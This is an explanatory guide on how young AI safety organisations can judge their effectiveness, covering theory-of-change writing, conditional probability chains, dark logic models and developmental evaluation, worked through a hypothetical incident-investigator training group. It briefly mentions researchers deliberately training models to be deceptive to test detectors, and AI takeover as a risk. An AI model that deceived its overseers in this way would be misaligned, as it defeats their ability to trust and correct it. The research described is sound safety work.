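# How new AI safety organisations can evaluate their effectiveness before outcomes are measurable

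## Why the outcomes cannot yet be measured

AI safety work aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of it happens in AI companies, universities and governments, but a growing part happens in small independent organisations, many only a few years old. Some do research, for example on how to tell whether an AI model is deceiving its users, and some train people who want to enter the field. Others advise governments, campaign for laws, write technical standards and test models against them, or explain the risks to the public. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counted 49 organisations in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. They had about 500 full-time staff, or roughly ten each, and the numbers of organisations and staff were both growing by about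 30% a year.

Philanthropic grants pay for most AI safety work. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave about $409 million in 2025. New organisations usually start with much smaller grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers $20,000 to $200,000 to start a project and run it for six to twelve months. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Founders therefore soon have to apply for more money, and funders will want to know whether the first grant did any good.

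A hypothetical organisation of six people spends $900,000 a year training engineers to investigate AI incidents (occasions when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so) and placing the engineers with regulators. It hopes to make an AI catastrophe less likely. How would the organisation, or its funder, find out whether it has?

### The basic terms

The vocabulary for such questions comes largely from foreign aid. In a forum post urging effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) to evaluate their own projects, Sophie Gulliver and Thomas Billington trace a project that supplies chlorine at water points from the chlorine to the lives saved. The main terms are easy to apply to this example.

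Stocking the dispensers is an *activity*. The chlorine that people draw from them is an *output*, something the project produces directly. An *outcome* is a change in what other people or institutions do, know or decide, such as households beginning to treat their drinking water. If all goes well, deaths from cholera then fall, and the project's *impact* is the part of that fall that would not have happened without it. Suppose that deaths drop by 50 in a year when the district also gained a clinic, and that 30 of those people would have lived without the project. The impact is 20 deaths prevented. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the project, which in this example means that the 30 live and the 20 die.

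*Monitoring* is routinely tracking whether planned work and its expected results are happening. For the water project, this might mean checking the dispensers regularly and asking households every quarter how often they use them. *Evaluation* is an evidence-based judgement of what the work achieved or is worth, usually done when someone has a decision to make. An evaluator might compare deaths in the area with deaths in similar places that had no dispensers.

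Not everyone uses these words in the same way. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), which is about the closest thing to a common standard, defines impacts as the ultimate or longer-term effects of an intervention, wanted or unwanted. It counts the skills people gain from an activity as outputs, because it treats outputs as whatever is within the team's control. The word "results" is looser and causes more trouble. INTRAC's *Outcomes Outputs and Impact* (2024) notes that some organisations use it only for what they have achieved and others for what they predict, so all the results in a grant report may be predictions.

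For the six-person organisation, teaching is the activity and a trained engineer is the output. An outcome would be a regulator hiring that engineer and then finding the cause of an incident. The impact would be any resulting reduction in the risk of catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise. The organisation's theory of change is made up of the steps from teaching to impact and the assumptions they rest on.

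### A catastrophe happens once or never

The water project can count deaths because there are many of them. The kind of AI catastrophe these organisations worry about would happen only once, or not at all if they succeed, so they have no comparable events to count.

It helps to see how far this is from a situation where ordinary statistics would work. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and that the six-person organisation brings it down to 9.9%. (The figures are only for illustration, and a tenth of a percentage point would be a spectacular achievement for six people.) Imagine a researcher who could run history many times over, with the organisation in one group of histories and without it in the other, and count the catastrophes in each. The usual formula for the number of histories needed in each group is

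n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the researcher accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and z₂ is 0.84 if she wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The first factor comes to about 7.85 and the bracket to about 0.179. The denominator is 0.001 squared, or one millionth. The answer is about 1.4 million histories in each group.

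The number of histories required is large almost entirely because the denominator is the square of the difference in risk. An effect ten times smaller therefore needs about a hundred times as many histories, or 141 million. Detecting the effect of an organisation that halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, would take about 430.

We can observe only one history, which gives us almost no evidence of whether the organisation made a difference. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that it had reduced the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point should raise that estimate to about 50.03% if the world comes through safely, and lower it to about 49.7% if there is a catastrophe. Better data collection will not change these figures, because they follow from the size of the effect and the fact that we have only one world to observe.

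### Delay, shared credit and the missing comparison

Outcomes nearer to the organisation do not have this problem, but many of them arrive late. A course might last four months and a regulator's hiring process most of a year. A junior investigator could then wait two more years for a serious case, and any change in the rules would come after that, long after the grant had run out.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, host Rob Wiblin compared earlier AI safety work to a pinball machine, in which the effects of an action bounced around for years before they reached the real world. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks that this has partly changed and that much safety work now gives clear feedback. For instance, researchers can deliberately train a model to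 be deceptive and see whether their detector catches it. This feedback is useful, but it shows only how well the detector catches planted deception. Whether the detector lowers the risk also depends on whether companies adopt it and whether deception that arises by accident resembles the planted kind.

Credit for an outcome is also hard to divide among the organisations that contributed to it. Suppose a regulator sets up an AI incident unit. The six-person organisation trained two of the unit's staff, a think tank drafted the proposal, and a newspaper ran the story that embarrassed the minister into acting. If the unit needed all three, each can truthfully claim that it would not exist without them, and a funder who adds up the claims will count one unit three times. If any two would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero even though together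 they brought the unit about. The OECD distinguishes *attribution*, which ties an observed change causally to a particular intervention, from *contribution*, the part an intervention plays alongside others. In policy work, contribution is often the most anyone can establish.

Even an organisation working alone would struggle to establish the counterfactual. Anyone can check that one of its graduates now investigates incidents at a regulator, but nobody can observe whether she would have applied there anyway, or whom the regulator would have hired in her place. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, written for evaluators at development banks, explains that a simple before-and-after comparison is enough close to a project's outputs, because the world without the project would look much like the world before it. Further along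 the causal chain, outside influences accumulate and the comparison becomes unreliable. For example, an engineer who could not reconstruct a model's failure in March but can in July very probably learned to do so on the course. If the regulator's enforcement record improves over five years, many other things could have caused it.

### Disagreement over whether the work helps

Many people in AI safety are unwilling to assume that whatever effect their work has is good. Luc Brinkman and colleagues give two examples in *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026). They write that Karnofsky thinks there is a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, and that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons. Both examples are broadly accurate, but they differ somewhat from what the two men said.

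The post's 49% is a paraphrase, as its footnote acknowledges. Wiblin had asked whether a well-defined safety project could be 60% likely to do good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that they were "worse than 51/49", and that further reflection would push them towards just over 50%, which makes harm slightly more likely than the post's figure does. His reasons were that research on making AI systems do what people intend might draw effort away from a different approach that would have worked, or might persuade people that the problem was solved when it was not. However, he was talking about effects on the whole long-run future, over billions of years, and he agreed that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the aim gets smaller.

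If a success and a backfire would be equally large, odds of 51 to 49 give an expected net benefit of 2% of that size, while odds of 60 to 40 give 20%. Learning more about whether work will help or backfire can therefore be worth far more than doubling the output.

Clifton's case is narrower than the post suggests. His organisation works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), by Clifton, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, explains that he had come to think we are "clueless about the sign" of work to reduce them, meaning that he could not say whether such work lowers or raises expected suffering. He thought it only plausible that the same holds for attempts to improve total welfare in general. Researchers on one of the centre's teams had reached a similar view, but the board and the other staff had not. Cook and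 Taylor took over, convinced that the work should continue. Taylor also left that summer, but according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), she did so because she expected to do more good on other questions about the long-term future. The case shows that well-informed colleagues can go through the same arguments for a year and still disagree about whether their work lowers or raises expected suffering, though it doesn't show that the centre's work did harm.

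Funders also find it hard to tell whether some projects do more good than harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $63 million in its main 2026 round. That year it formed a panel of nine outside organisations to advise on proposals whose balance of good and harm "is in live debate". Manifund reports that the panel received 30 to 35 of these proposals and has no power to decide on them. For the six-person organisation, the worry might be that AI companies hire away its best graduates, who by then know how regulators think, or that a regulator's competent-looking incident unit reassures a public that ought to stay worried. Counting placements would not help to show whether either was happening, because the count would go up in both cases.

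### Hidden failure

Brinkman and colleagues use the term *hidden failure* for a project that does no good without the people running it noticing. They treat impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Low adoption is easy to see, since nobody reads the paper or applies for the course. But a project that addresses the wrong problem, or offers a solution that does not work, can still have users, citations and funding, so its low effectiveness can go unnoticed for years.

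A company has some protection against this, because customers tend to stop paying for products they get nothing from. A charity's funder pays for a service that someone else receives, and may be no better able than the founder to tell whether it works. One commenter on the post objected that profit can still be harder to achieve than impact, because many more people compete for it. That may well be right, but competition also removes firms that fail, and no similar pressure removes a popular charity that has no effect.

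The six-person organisation could fail in this way even if every course were full and every graduate placed. The regulators might have assigned the graduates to answer public enquiries. Or the graduates might investigate incidents well, but the incidents that reach regulators might be billing errors and unfair credit scores, which have little to do with how a catastrophe would start. The organisation could discover the first failure with a few phone calls, but identifying the second would require people to debate what causes catastrophes, and they might not reach agreement.

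### Beyond measurement, too early, or untried

"We can't measure our impact" can thus describe several different situations. Some quantities are beyond measurement, meaning no amount of money or time would produce the data. Others are too early to measure, because the event has not happened yet but will leave a trace when it does. Others are untried, meaning someone could collect the evidence now but nobody has. The six-person organisation might sort the questions it faces at the end of its first year as follows.

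| Question | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has the organisation lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe? | Beyond measurement | There is one history and nothing to compare it with |
| Do graduates still work for regulators after two years? | Too early | The first class finished six months ago |
| Have graduates found causes that regulators would have missed? | Too early | None has yet led an investigation |
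| Can graduates reconstruct a staged incident better than before the course? | Untried | It would take one exercise, run twice |
| What do regulators actually ask graduates to do? | Untried | Nobody has phoned them |
| Would the same people have joined regulators anyway? | Untried, and open only to estimate | Rejected applicants' careers would give a rough comparison |

The untried category is probably larger than most organisations would admit. Gulliver and Billington found that effective altruist groups used evaluation unevenly and mostly in global health. Elsewhere they often saw groups that tracked only whether they had delivered what they promised, or that had made nobody responsible for finding out more. They also write that organisations concerned with the long-term future cannot run randomised trials or the near equivalents. This is true of final outcomes, for the reasons the parallel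 histories show, but it is too broad as a general rule. A training programme with more good applicants than places could allocate some places by lottery, then compare what those who got in and those who missed out can do a year later.

If a quantity cannot be measured, a founder can only argue for an estimate and show what it is based on. If it is too early to measure, she can write down now what she expects to see and the date she will check, since "too early" tends to become permanent without a date. If nobody has tried to measure it, someone has to be given the budget and the job of doing so. A team of six cannot pursue every such question, and some will not be worth the cost, but deciding against a $5,000 survey is different from telling a funder that the answer is unknowable.

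## Writing a theory of change that evidence could contradict

A written theory of change can help a founder with $5,000 for a survey decide which of her beliefs to test. Evaluators in the United States developed the method in the 1990s, when they faced a similar problem. Foundations were paying for comprehensive community initiatives, which tried to reduce poverty in a neighbourhood by working on its schools, health care, housing and jobs at once. The evaluators couldn't randomly assign whole neighbourhoods to these programmes, and they didn't know how many years the effects would take to appear.

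Carol Weiss argued in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) that every programme rests on some theory of how and why it will work, though the people running it may never have put it into words. She proposed that evaluators help them spell it out in small steps, then collect data on those steps to find out which assumptions fail and where. Her essay appeared in a book from the Aspen Institute, whose Roundtable on Community Change later turned the idea into a planning method.

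Weiss's example was job training for disadvantaged young people, which she broke into fifteen steps. Trainees have to hear about the programme, sign up, attend and learn. Employers then have to hire them, and they have to stay in the job. The skills may not match the jobs on offer, and many trainees who find work soon leave it. Weiss wrote that because programmes could fail at so many steps, even the best raised employment by only 5 to 10 percent. A course that places engineers with regulators has most of the same steps, and several more after the engineers are hired.

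*Applying a Theory of Change Approach* (James Connell and Anne Kubisch, 1998) says that a theory should be plausible, doable and testable, where testable means specific and complete enough for an evaluator to track. Connell and Kubisch had noticed that evaluators and practitioners are good at explaining a result once they know it, but much worse at committing to a prediction beforehand. When they asked community groups what the groups expected to be doing in the fifth year, a common answer was "Ask us in the fourth year". The habit persisted after those programmes, and Patricia Rogers's *Theory-Based Evaluation*, which reviewed ten years of the method, found it commonplace but often used simplistically.

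### Starting from the goal

Andrea Anderson's *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change* describes the Aspen procedure. A group first agrees on its long-term goal, then works backwards for three to five steps, asking each time what would have to be true just before the later outcome could happen. The group maps only outcomes at this stage and adds activities later, when it can see what they are for.

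The six-person organisation's map might be as follows. An AI catastrophe becomes less likely if companies and regulators fix the weaknesses that could cause one. To fix those weaknesses, they need to know why systems fail. Regulators can find out if they employ people who can investigate failures, which is possible only if enough such people exist.

Most founders start with an activity, such as a course, because they already know how to run it. *Nailing the basics* (2023), a guide from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, recommends working backwards from the outcome to guard against confirmation bias. The founder then has to ask which activity would best produce that outcome, when she might otherwise have looked for evidence in favour of the one she had chosen. In this case, working backwards turns up alternatives to the course. Regulators could borrow investigators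 from aviation safety boards, or a law could require AI companies to publish their own investigations. It is useful to know whether either would work better before hiring teachers.

The top of the map is harder to fill in for AI than for a neighbourhood, because people disagree about what safety would look like. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (Katzke and Bullock, Convergence Analysis, 2024) borrows a military term for this. A *theory of victory* describes an endgame in which the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either permanently or for long enough to plan carefully, and a plausible strategy for reaching it. The paper discusses three: an international moratorium on advanced AI, a single well-controlled AI system or agency that enforces safety, and developing defensive technology faster than offensive technology. It doesn't choose between them, and suggests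 that someone with no clear favourite might prefer work that supports several. For example, regulators with good investigators could help to police a moratorium and to show which defences are failing. The six-person organisation can therefore leave the dispute open, although it is easy to claim that almost any project supports several theories of victory.

Anderson's procedure requires outcomes that are each necessary for the goal and together sufficient. A small organisation cannot meet that standard with its own work, since AI might well become safer without any of its graduates. It can still map all the outcomes and mark those that depend on others. One of these is a law that lets regulators demand a company's records, without which even an excellent investigator would have little to investigate.

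### Turning the map into claims

The boxes on such a map tend to contain phrases like "stronger regulatory capacity", which nobody can check. Anderson asks planners to predict who or what will change, from what starting point, by how much and by when. Charity Entrepreneurship also recommends naming the person who acts in each step. For example, writing "parents bring children to immunization camps" instead of "children are brought to immunization camps" makes it easier to think of reasons why parents might not.

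For each claim, the organisation should also record the current evidence, the probability that the claim is true, and an observation that would lower that probability. Without that last entry, people can read almost any result as support. Weiss warned that a theory may be impossible to test unless the people who hold it also state what they are *not* assuming. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar practice for regulation, in which policymakers write down how a harm arises, where they could intervene, and what data would change their minds about the cause.

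Suppose the six-person organisation writes its theory at the end of its first year, when one class has graduated and a second is about to start. The figures are invented, and each probability assumes that the links above it have held.

| Link | Claim | Present evidence | Probability | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able engineers finish the course | 16 of the 20 experienced engineers in the second class finish by June | 17 of 20 finished the first course | 90% | Three leave in the first month |
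| Graduates meet the standard regulators need | By July, 12 of them reconstruct a staged incident well enough to satisfy two regulators' own investigators | Former investigators wrote the syllabus, but nobody has tested a graduate | 70% | The investigators pass only eight |
| Regulators hire them and had nobody as good | Within a year, regulators hire six of them to investigate incidents, and had no equally good candidates | Regulators hired four from the first class, but nobody has asked who else applied | 40% | Hiring managers describe runners-up who were just as able |
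| Their investigations change rules or company practice | Within four years, a regulator changes a rule or a company changes a practice because of something one of them found | Air accident investigators have often done this; no graduate has yet led a case | 30% | Companies ignore the first three reports |
| Those changes lower severe risk | The change closes off a way in which severe harm could happen | Argument only | 20% | The cases all concern billing errors and unfair credit scores |

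The hiring link contains two claims, and the organisation should estimate them separately. It might think there is an 80% chance that regulators will hire six graduates and, if they do, a 50% chance that they would otherwise have had nobody as good. Multiplying these gives the 40% in the table. Charity Entrepreneurship makes the same point about "government introduces and enforces regulation", since a government could introduce a regulation without enforcing it.

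### Four kinds of assumption

Every link rests on four kinds of assumption, and a team that has argued at length about one can easily have forgotten the others.

The most obvious assumption is that the activity causes the change. If graduates can reconstruct an incident in July, the course should be the reason, and the skill should carry over from a staged exercise to a real case with missing records and a hostile company.

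The change also has to be *needed*. Regulators may be short of engineers but even shorter of lawyers, or they may lack the legal power to see a company's records, in which case better engineers would make little difference. A founder who trains engineers is badly placed to notice this, because everyone she meets agrees that engineers are scarce.

A third assumption is that the change *would not have happened anyway*. Connell and Kubisch hoped that a theory of change would help to show this. If everyone agrees in advance which activities should lead to which outcomes, and events then go more or less as expected, the parties will credit the programme. They admitted that this is weaker than evidence from random assignment. Even if all the parties credit the course, the engineers might have joined regulators without it. Weiss cites a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego that policymakers regarded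 as a great success. After two years, the share of participants in work was about 6 percent higher than in a control group, and by the fifth year some of the difference had faded. Someone who counted every participant with a job would have credited the programme with many people who would have found work on their own.

The last assumption is that the work *does no harm*. Anderson sorts assumptions into those about what the goal requires, those that link activities to outcomes, and those about the surrounding conditions. None of these categories directly covers harm, but training and teaching can backfire. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* (2025) reports that a British trial of the school improvement programme Achievement for All found adverse effects on academic outcomes it was supposed to improve, such as reading progress.

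Public health researchers have a tool for this called a dark logic model, a second diagram that traces how a programme might do harm. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)* (2018), the protocol for a trial of volunteer "alcohol health champions", describes three ways to fill one in, taken from Bonell and colleagues: thinking through how institutions might react in unintended ways, looking at what happened in similar programmes, and asking people who know the local conditions. According to the protocol, few evaluations do any of this.

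The six-person organisation might ask where its students come from. If many leave safety teams at AI companies to take the course, the course could be weakening the teams that would have to fix the problems its graduates find. The organisation could write this as a claim that it can check with a few emails, such as "more than five of the 20 left a safety job to enrol, and their employers had not replaced them six months later".

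### Multiplying the links

The probabilities in the table are conditional, so the chance that the whole chain holds is their product. If L₁ to L₅ are the five links in order, and the upright bar means "given", then

P(all five) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × P(L₄ | L₁, L₂, L₃) × P(L₅ | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

= 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. If one class takes up the year's $900,000, the organisation is paying roughly $60 million for each time the chain would work from end to end. That could be a bargain or a waste, depending on how much the change in a rule or practice would lower the risk, which the product leaves out.

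The exercise is more useful for comparing links than for estimating the total. If every student were certain to finish, the total would rise only from 1.5% to 1.7%. If the organisation could choose its cases so that the final link rose from 20% to 40%, the total would double. This comparison matters because a team of teachers will naturally want to spend its time on the course.

The most common mistake in calculating the total is to treat the links as independent. Suppose there is a 40% chance that regulators are serious about technical investigation, and a 60% chance that they mostly want to look busy. Serious regulators would be 70% likely to make the hires in the table and the others 20%, which averages out at the table's 40%. Once hired, graduates have a 42% chance of changing a rule or practice if the regulators are serious, and a 2% chance if they are not. Because serious regulators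 are more likely to hire, the chance that regulators are serious rises from 40% to 70% (0.28 out of 0.40) once they have made the hires. The probability for the next link is therefore 0.7 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 30%. Someone who ignored the hiring when estimating that link would get 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 18%, and the total would fall from 1.5% to 0.9%.

An estimate based on how regulators recruit average engineers could also be too high. AI companies will offer more to better graduates, so success in the exam may make graduates less likely to go to a regulator.

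Dividing the chain into more links can also make the overall estimate too low. Ten links at 80% each come to 11%. Splitting a link should leave the total unchanged, because each piece must be likelier than the whole, but people are reluctant to write a figure as high as 97%. The thresholds also lower the estimate somewhat, since the table counts five hires as a failure when they would be nearly as good as six.

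The product also covers only one route. Weiss gives the example of a counselling programme, which might help a young woman through emotional support, practical information, a role model or a referral elsewhere, and she advises following several such routes until the evidence shows that one has petered out. Graduates whom no regulator hires might join the incident teams of AI companies and change practice from inside. Suppose that, once 12 graduates have passed the exam, this route has a 3% chance of lowering severe risk. The regulator route has 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4%, from the same point. If the two are independent from there on, the chance that at least one works is

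0.9 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.976 × 0.97) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4%, more than twice the original figure. But both routes assume that everyday incidents reveal something about how a catastrophe would start. If that is wrong, they fail together, and in the extreme case where the weaker route succeeds only when the stronger one does, the total is just 1.9%. A second route adds most when it doesn't rest on the same doubtful belief.

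### Theories that nobody could prove wrong

One of Charity Entrepreneurship's short examples of a bad theory of change is "Publish research ⭢ lives are saved". Another describes an imaginary research organisation that reviews literature, finds insights that seem useful and publishes them, but it stops before reaching a goal. The usual AI safety version goes from "we publish a paper on deceptive models" to "AI risk falls", which leaves out everyone who would have to read the paper, believe it and do something expensive in response. Including these people makes the theory look much less likely to work.

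Links that no evidence could contradict can be hard to spot. "We raise awareness among policymakers" is true if one policymaker opens an email. "Our graduates go on to influential careers" can fit almost any career if nobody has defined "influential". Other theories were testable once, but their owners stopped checking them. Charity Entrepreneurship calls this "set and forget", and admits that it had no theory of change on its own website until it published its guide. In healthcare, *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* (2025) sets out an ordinary and a dark logic model for treating patients at home, and says both are likely to need updating as evidence arrives and practice changes.

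Public reviews of a young AI safety organisation's theory of change are rare, but the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre that gives office space and support to small organisations and individual researchers, received a short one. After it opened in September 2023, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues posted its plans and a causal diagram on a forum for effective altruists. One commenter welcomed the project and raised three concerns. The first was that theories of change tend to be neglected once written, especially when they show a route to the goal without saying who does what by when. The second was that the last stages of LISA's theory relied on a single channel. The third was that a theory with many stages has many chances to fail or fall behind while AI moves fast.

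The complaint about dates seems right in substance. The post does have a two-year horizon, but the first hope listed for that date is to "be a premier AI safety research centre" that has housed significant contributions, with no numbers and no indication of who would judge. A claim that evidence could contradict would be something like "two years after opening, 15 of the 40 people who have had a desk for six months work full-time on AI safety, and at least five of them had no other offer in the field".

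LISA planned to support a wide range of research agendas so that they would not all fail together. This is sensible, but it spreads the risk only in the early part of the chain. If every agenda depends on a single channel at the end, such as AI companies choosing to adopt the results, they could still all fail there. The commenter proposed a critical path plan, like the one NASA used for Apollo. That would have helped with the dates, because it identifies the sequence of tasks that determines how soon a project can finish, but it would not have added a second channel.

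The post's theory of change also includes a step that is hard to contradict with evidence. Fox and colleagues list failure to attract and retain top researchers as a risk, but they count a resident leaving for a safety job in industry as a success. Both positions are reasonable, but together they mean that staying and leaving can both be taken as support for the theory, unless LISA also states which departures would count against it, such as moves to work unrelated to safety.

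Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant to LISA of about $1.65 million in March of that year. The grant is some evidence in LISA's favour, because an informed funder thought the centre worth supporting, but it does not test any of the links between desks in London and safer AI. LISA has also set out its strategy in a separate document with a reworded mission. This suggests that its staff revisited the first text, but it does not show whether they changed any link because of evidence.

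### Funders who back the researcher

For years, much of the money for technical AI safety did not depend on having a theory of change that evidence could contradict. Ajeya Cotra, who took over Open Philanthropy's grants in that area in late 2023, said in an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025 that most decisions from 2015 to 2022 seemed to be based on rules of thumb like "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety". Nobody had fully spelled out how a given line of research would lead to a technique, or how the technique would fit into a plan to stop AI systems from taking over.

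Cotra argued that working out a view on every research direction changes the details of a funder's decisions. A grantmaker who knows what she wants from a line of research can work with researchers to find a better version of their idea. Cotra still called the old approach of spreading grants across directions from the start "totally reasonable". She acknowledged that forming these views takes a great deal of time, during which the money goes unspent, and that thoughtful people will still disagree afterwards, so the funder will want to spread its grants anyway. She called the other benefits of forming these views nebulous and conceded that she might not be great at defending them.

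She eventually compromised. For renewals and for people her team already knew, she relied mainly on track record and on whether the applicant seemed to share the goal. She saved the fuller reasoning for a few bets of her own, chiefly a call for proposals on tests of what AI agents can do. That call was much narrower than the organisation's earlier ones and came with a much more detailed justification.

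Judging the researcher is also a theory of change, with one very large link, which is that able people who care about the problem will find something useful to do. That may often be true, especially in early research, where nobody can predict the useful result. The argument is weaker for the six-person organisation, because its founders have no long record to judge and its plan depends on decisions by regulators and companies, however able its own staff are. The organisation also has much less work to do than Cotra, who was trying to reach a view on a whole field. That takes months, while five rows about one course might take a week, including the phone calls to regulators.

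## Running a developmental evaluation

Once the six-person organisation has written down its theory of change, it will start to find mistakes in the theory and alter the course to match. These changes are sensible, but they make the course hard to evaluate in the usual way, which requires a programme to stay roughly the same while an evaluator measures whether it works. *Developmental evaluation* is a method for teams that are still inventing their programme. The evaluator works inside the team and gathers evidence to guide each change.

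Developmental evaluation began with an argument between Michael Quinn Patton and the staff of a programme that trained community leaders in rural Minnesota. Patton, who describes the episode in *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned* (2010), had a five-year contract to evaluate the programme. The first half was for *formative evaluation*, which improves a programme model until it is ready for a final judgement. The staff eagerly used his feedback to widen recruitment, add exercises and start supporting graduates after the course. The second half was for *summative evaluation*, which judges whether a settled programme works. For this half, Patton told the staff that they could make no more changes, because he could attribute results to the programme only if every group of trainees got the same training.

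The staff refused because they wanted to keep adapting the programme to differences between their communities, the arrival of immigrants and the spread of the internet to small towns. The director asked whether evaluators had anything to offer besides formative and summative evaluation. Patton admits that they didn't, and that he made up the phrase "developmental evaluation" on the spot.

He and two colleagues then joined the programme's design team, which also included psychologists, trainers and a funder. They stayed for more than six years and used a different evaluation design each year, drawing on surveys, interviews, field observation, case studies and cost analyses. They never did a summative evaluation or wrote a final report. The foundation's board still had to decide periodically whether to keep funding the programme, and relied on the evaluators' records of what had changed and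 the results. Patton describes many changes to the programme, but he doesn't estimate how much the communities gained from it.

### How the three purposes differ

Formative, summative and developmental evaluators can all use the same surveys and interviews, but they differ in what they want to find out and how much they let the team change.

Suppose the six-person organisation has settled on a four-month course with a staged incident at the end. A formative evaluator would look for ways to get more students through the exercise, such as better case material. A summative evaluator would want the organisation to keep the course unchanged for a while, and would then judge whether graduates investigate better than similar engineers who never took it. A developmental evaluator would leave open whether the organisation should teach a course at all. If regulators needed a team they could call in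 for a fortnight, the organisation might stop teaching and provide that service instead.

The evaluator Bob Stake compared formative evaluation to a cook tasting the soup, and summative evaluation to the guests tasting it. Patton adds that developmental evaluation starts earlier, while the chef is walking round the market wondering what to make.

Patton also gives a long table of contrasts between traditional and developmental evaluation, and warns that any one of them can be disputed. A new AI safety organisation should reject at least his claim that counterfactuals are meaningless in complex settings because too many things interact for anyone to say what would otherwise have happened. That may be true of the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it is too pessimistic about judging whether a particular engineer would have joined a regulator without the course. A team can still ask such questions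 in a developmental evaluation, which Patton says can use any design, including a randomised trial.

### Where the method fits

Patton lists five situations that suit developmental evaluation. The examples in the table come from *A Developmental Evaluation Companion* (2021), a guide by the practitioners Gamble, McKegg and Cabaj.

| Situation | Example | Does the six-person organisation meet it? |
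|---|---|---|
| Adapting a programme to conditions that keep changing | A mentoring organisation changes how it hires as its community becomes more diverse | Partly: AI systems and regulations change between one class and the next |
| Adapting principles that worked elsewhere | A coalition against homelessness applies common principles in very different neighbourhoods | Yes: former accident investigators wrote its syllabus |
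| Responding quickly to a crisis | Health agencies get rapid feedback on their response to COVID-19 | No, though a serious AI incident could change that |
| Developing an idea until ordinary evaluation can test it | An innovation lab tries out ideas for energy projects led by Indigenous communities | Yes: it has taught the course once |
| Changing a whole system at several levels | An environmental group tries to transform logging in British Columbia | No: it works on one part of one system |

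Most new AI safety organisations are developing an idea they haven't yet shown to work. Patton expects this kind of developmental evaluation to end once the team has a model, when formative and then summative evaluation can replace it. Programmes that keep adapting to new conditions, as the one in Minnesota did, may never reach that point.

Some young organisations will also fit other descriptions. A group that lobbies for AI laws, for example, may have to replace its whole plan in the week a government publishes a bill. Six people running a course would learn more by evaluating the course than by treating their work as an attempt to change a whole system, though that label is tempting for anyone who hopes to prevent a catastrophe.

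By 2021 the World Food Programme, UN Women and many anti-poverty projects had used developmental evaluation, according to Patton's foreword to the guide by Gamble and colleagues. Neither the guide nor the research on the method at the US aid agency mentions an AI safety organisation that has used it. Some AI safety organisations may well work in a similar way without calling it developmental evaluation.

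Developmental evaluation is a poor choice for a programme that is no longer changing. *A Developmental Evaluation Primer* (Gamble, 2008) recommends a summative evaluation when a team wants to know whether something works but doesn't intend to change it. This can apply to part of an organisation. If the six people are happy with their admissions process, they can check once whether it picks good students and put the rest of their effort into what they are still unsure about.

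Developmental evaluation is also a poor choice for a team that doesn't want bad news. Gamble and colleagues have seen evaluations that were developmental in name only, in organisations that had little interest in changing anything. One way to check is to ask when the team last dropped something it liked because of evidence. If nobody can think of an example, the team probably won't act on an evaluator's notes.

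Lastly, a developmental evaluation won't satisfy a funder who needs a verdict. Gamble thinks it is probably the wrong approach if the only person waiting for the results is outside the team. A funder deciding in September whether to renew a grant will want to know whether the course taught people anything, and can't learn that from a history of how the syllabus changed. The organisation would do better to run the same staged incident before and after the course and report both scores.

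### A month's work

An organisation first has to decide who will be the evaluator. Gamble discusses an outside consultant, a trusted peer and a member of staff. Consultants bring an outside perspective but have to be paid for as long as the work lasts, which nobody can predict. Staff see more of what happens, but their other duties tend to leave too little time for evaluation. He advises against choosing the leader, who is usually too absorbed in building the programme.

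A peer can be a good compromise. When the new director of the Old Brewery Mission, a homeless shelter in Montreal, wanted to know what to change, he asked Michel Simard, who had run a similar shelter in another city. Simard spent two days a week there for nine weeks, talking to residents and watching how it worked, and then wrote a long report with some challenging recommendations. Gamble writes that they were taken seriously because Simard knew the field, had the trust of staff and managers, and had nothing to gain from the outcome.

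The six-person organisation could give the role to its operations manager, who does no teaching, and ask someone from another training organisation to talk with her for an hour each month. *Developmental Evaluation in Theory versus Practice* (Esper, Fatehi and Baylor, 2021) quotes an evaluator who valued having a colleague to pull her "out of the weeds" about once a week and tell her when things were getting personal.

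Each month the evaluator and the founder choose one or two questions that bear on a decision they must make soon. In February the second class is about to start and the syllabus is still open, so they choose to investigate what regulators ask graduates to do, which nobody has yet tried to find out.

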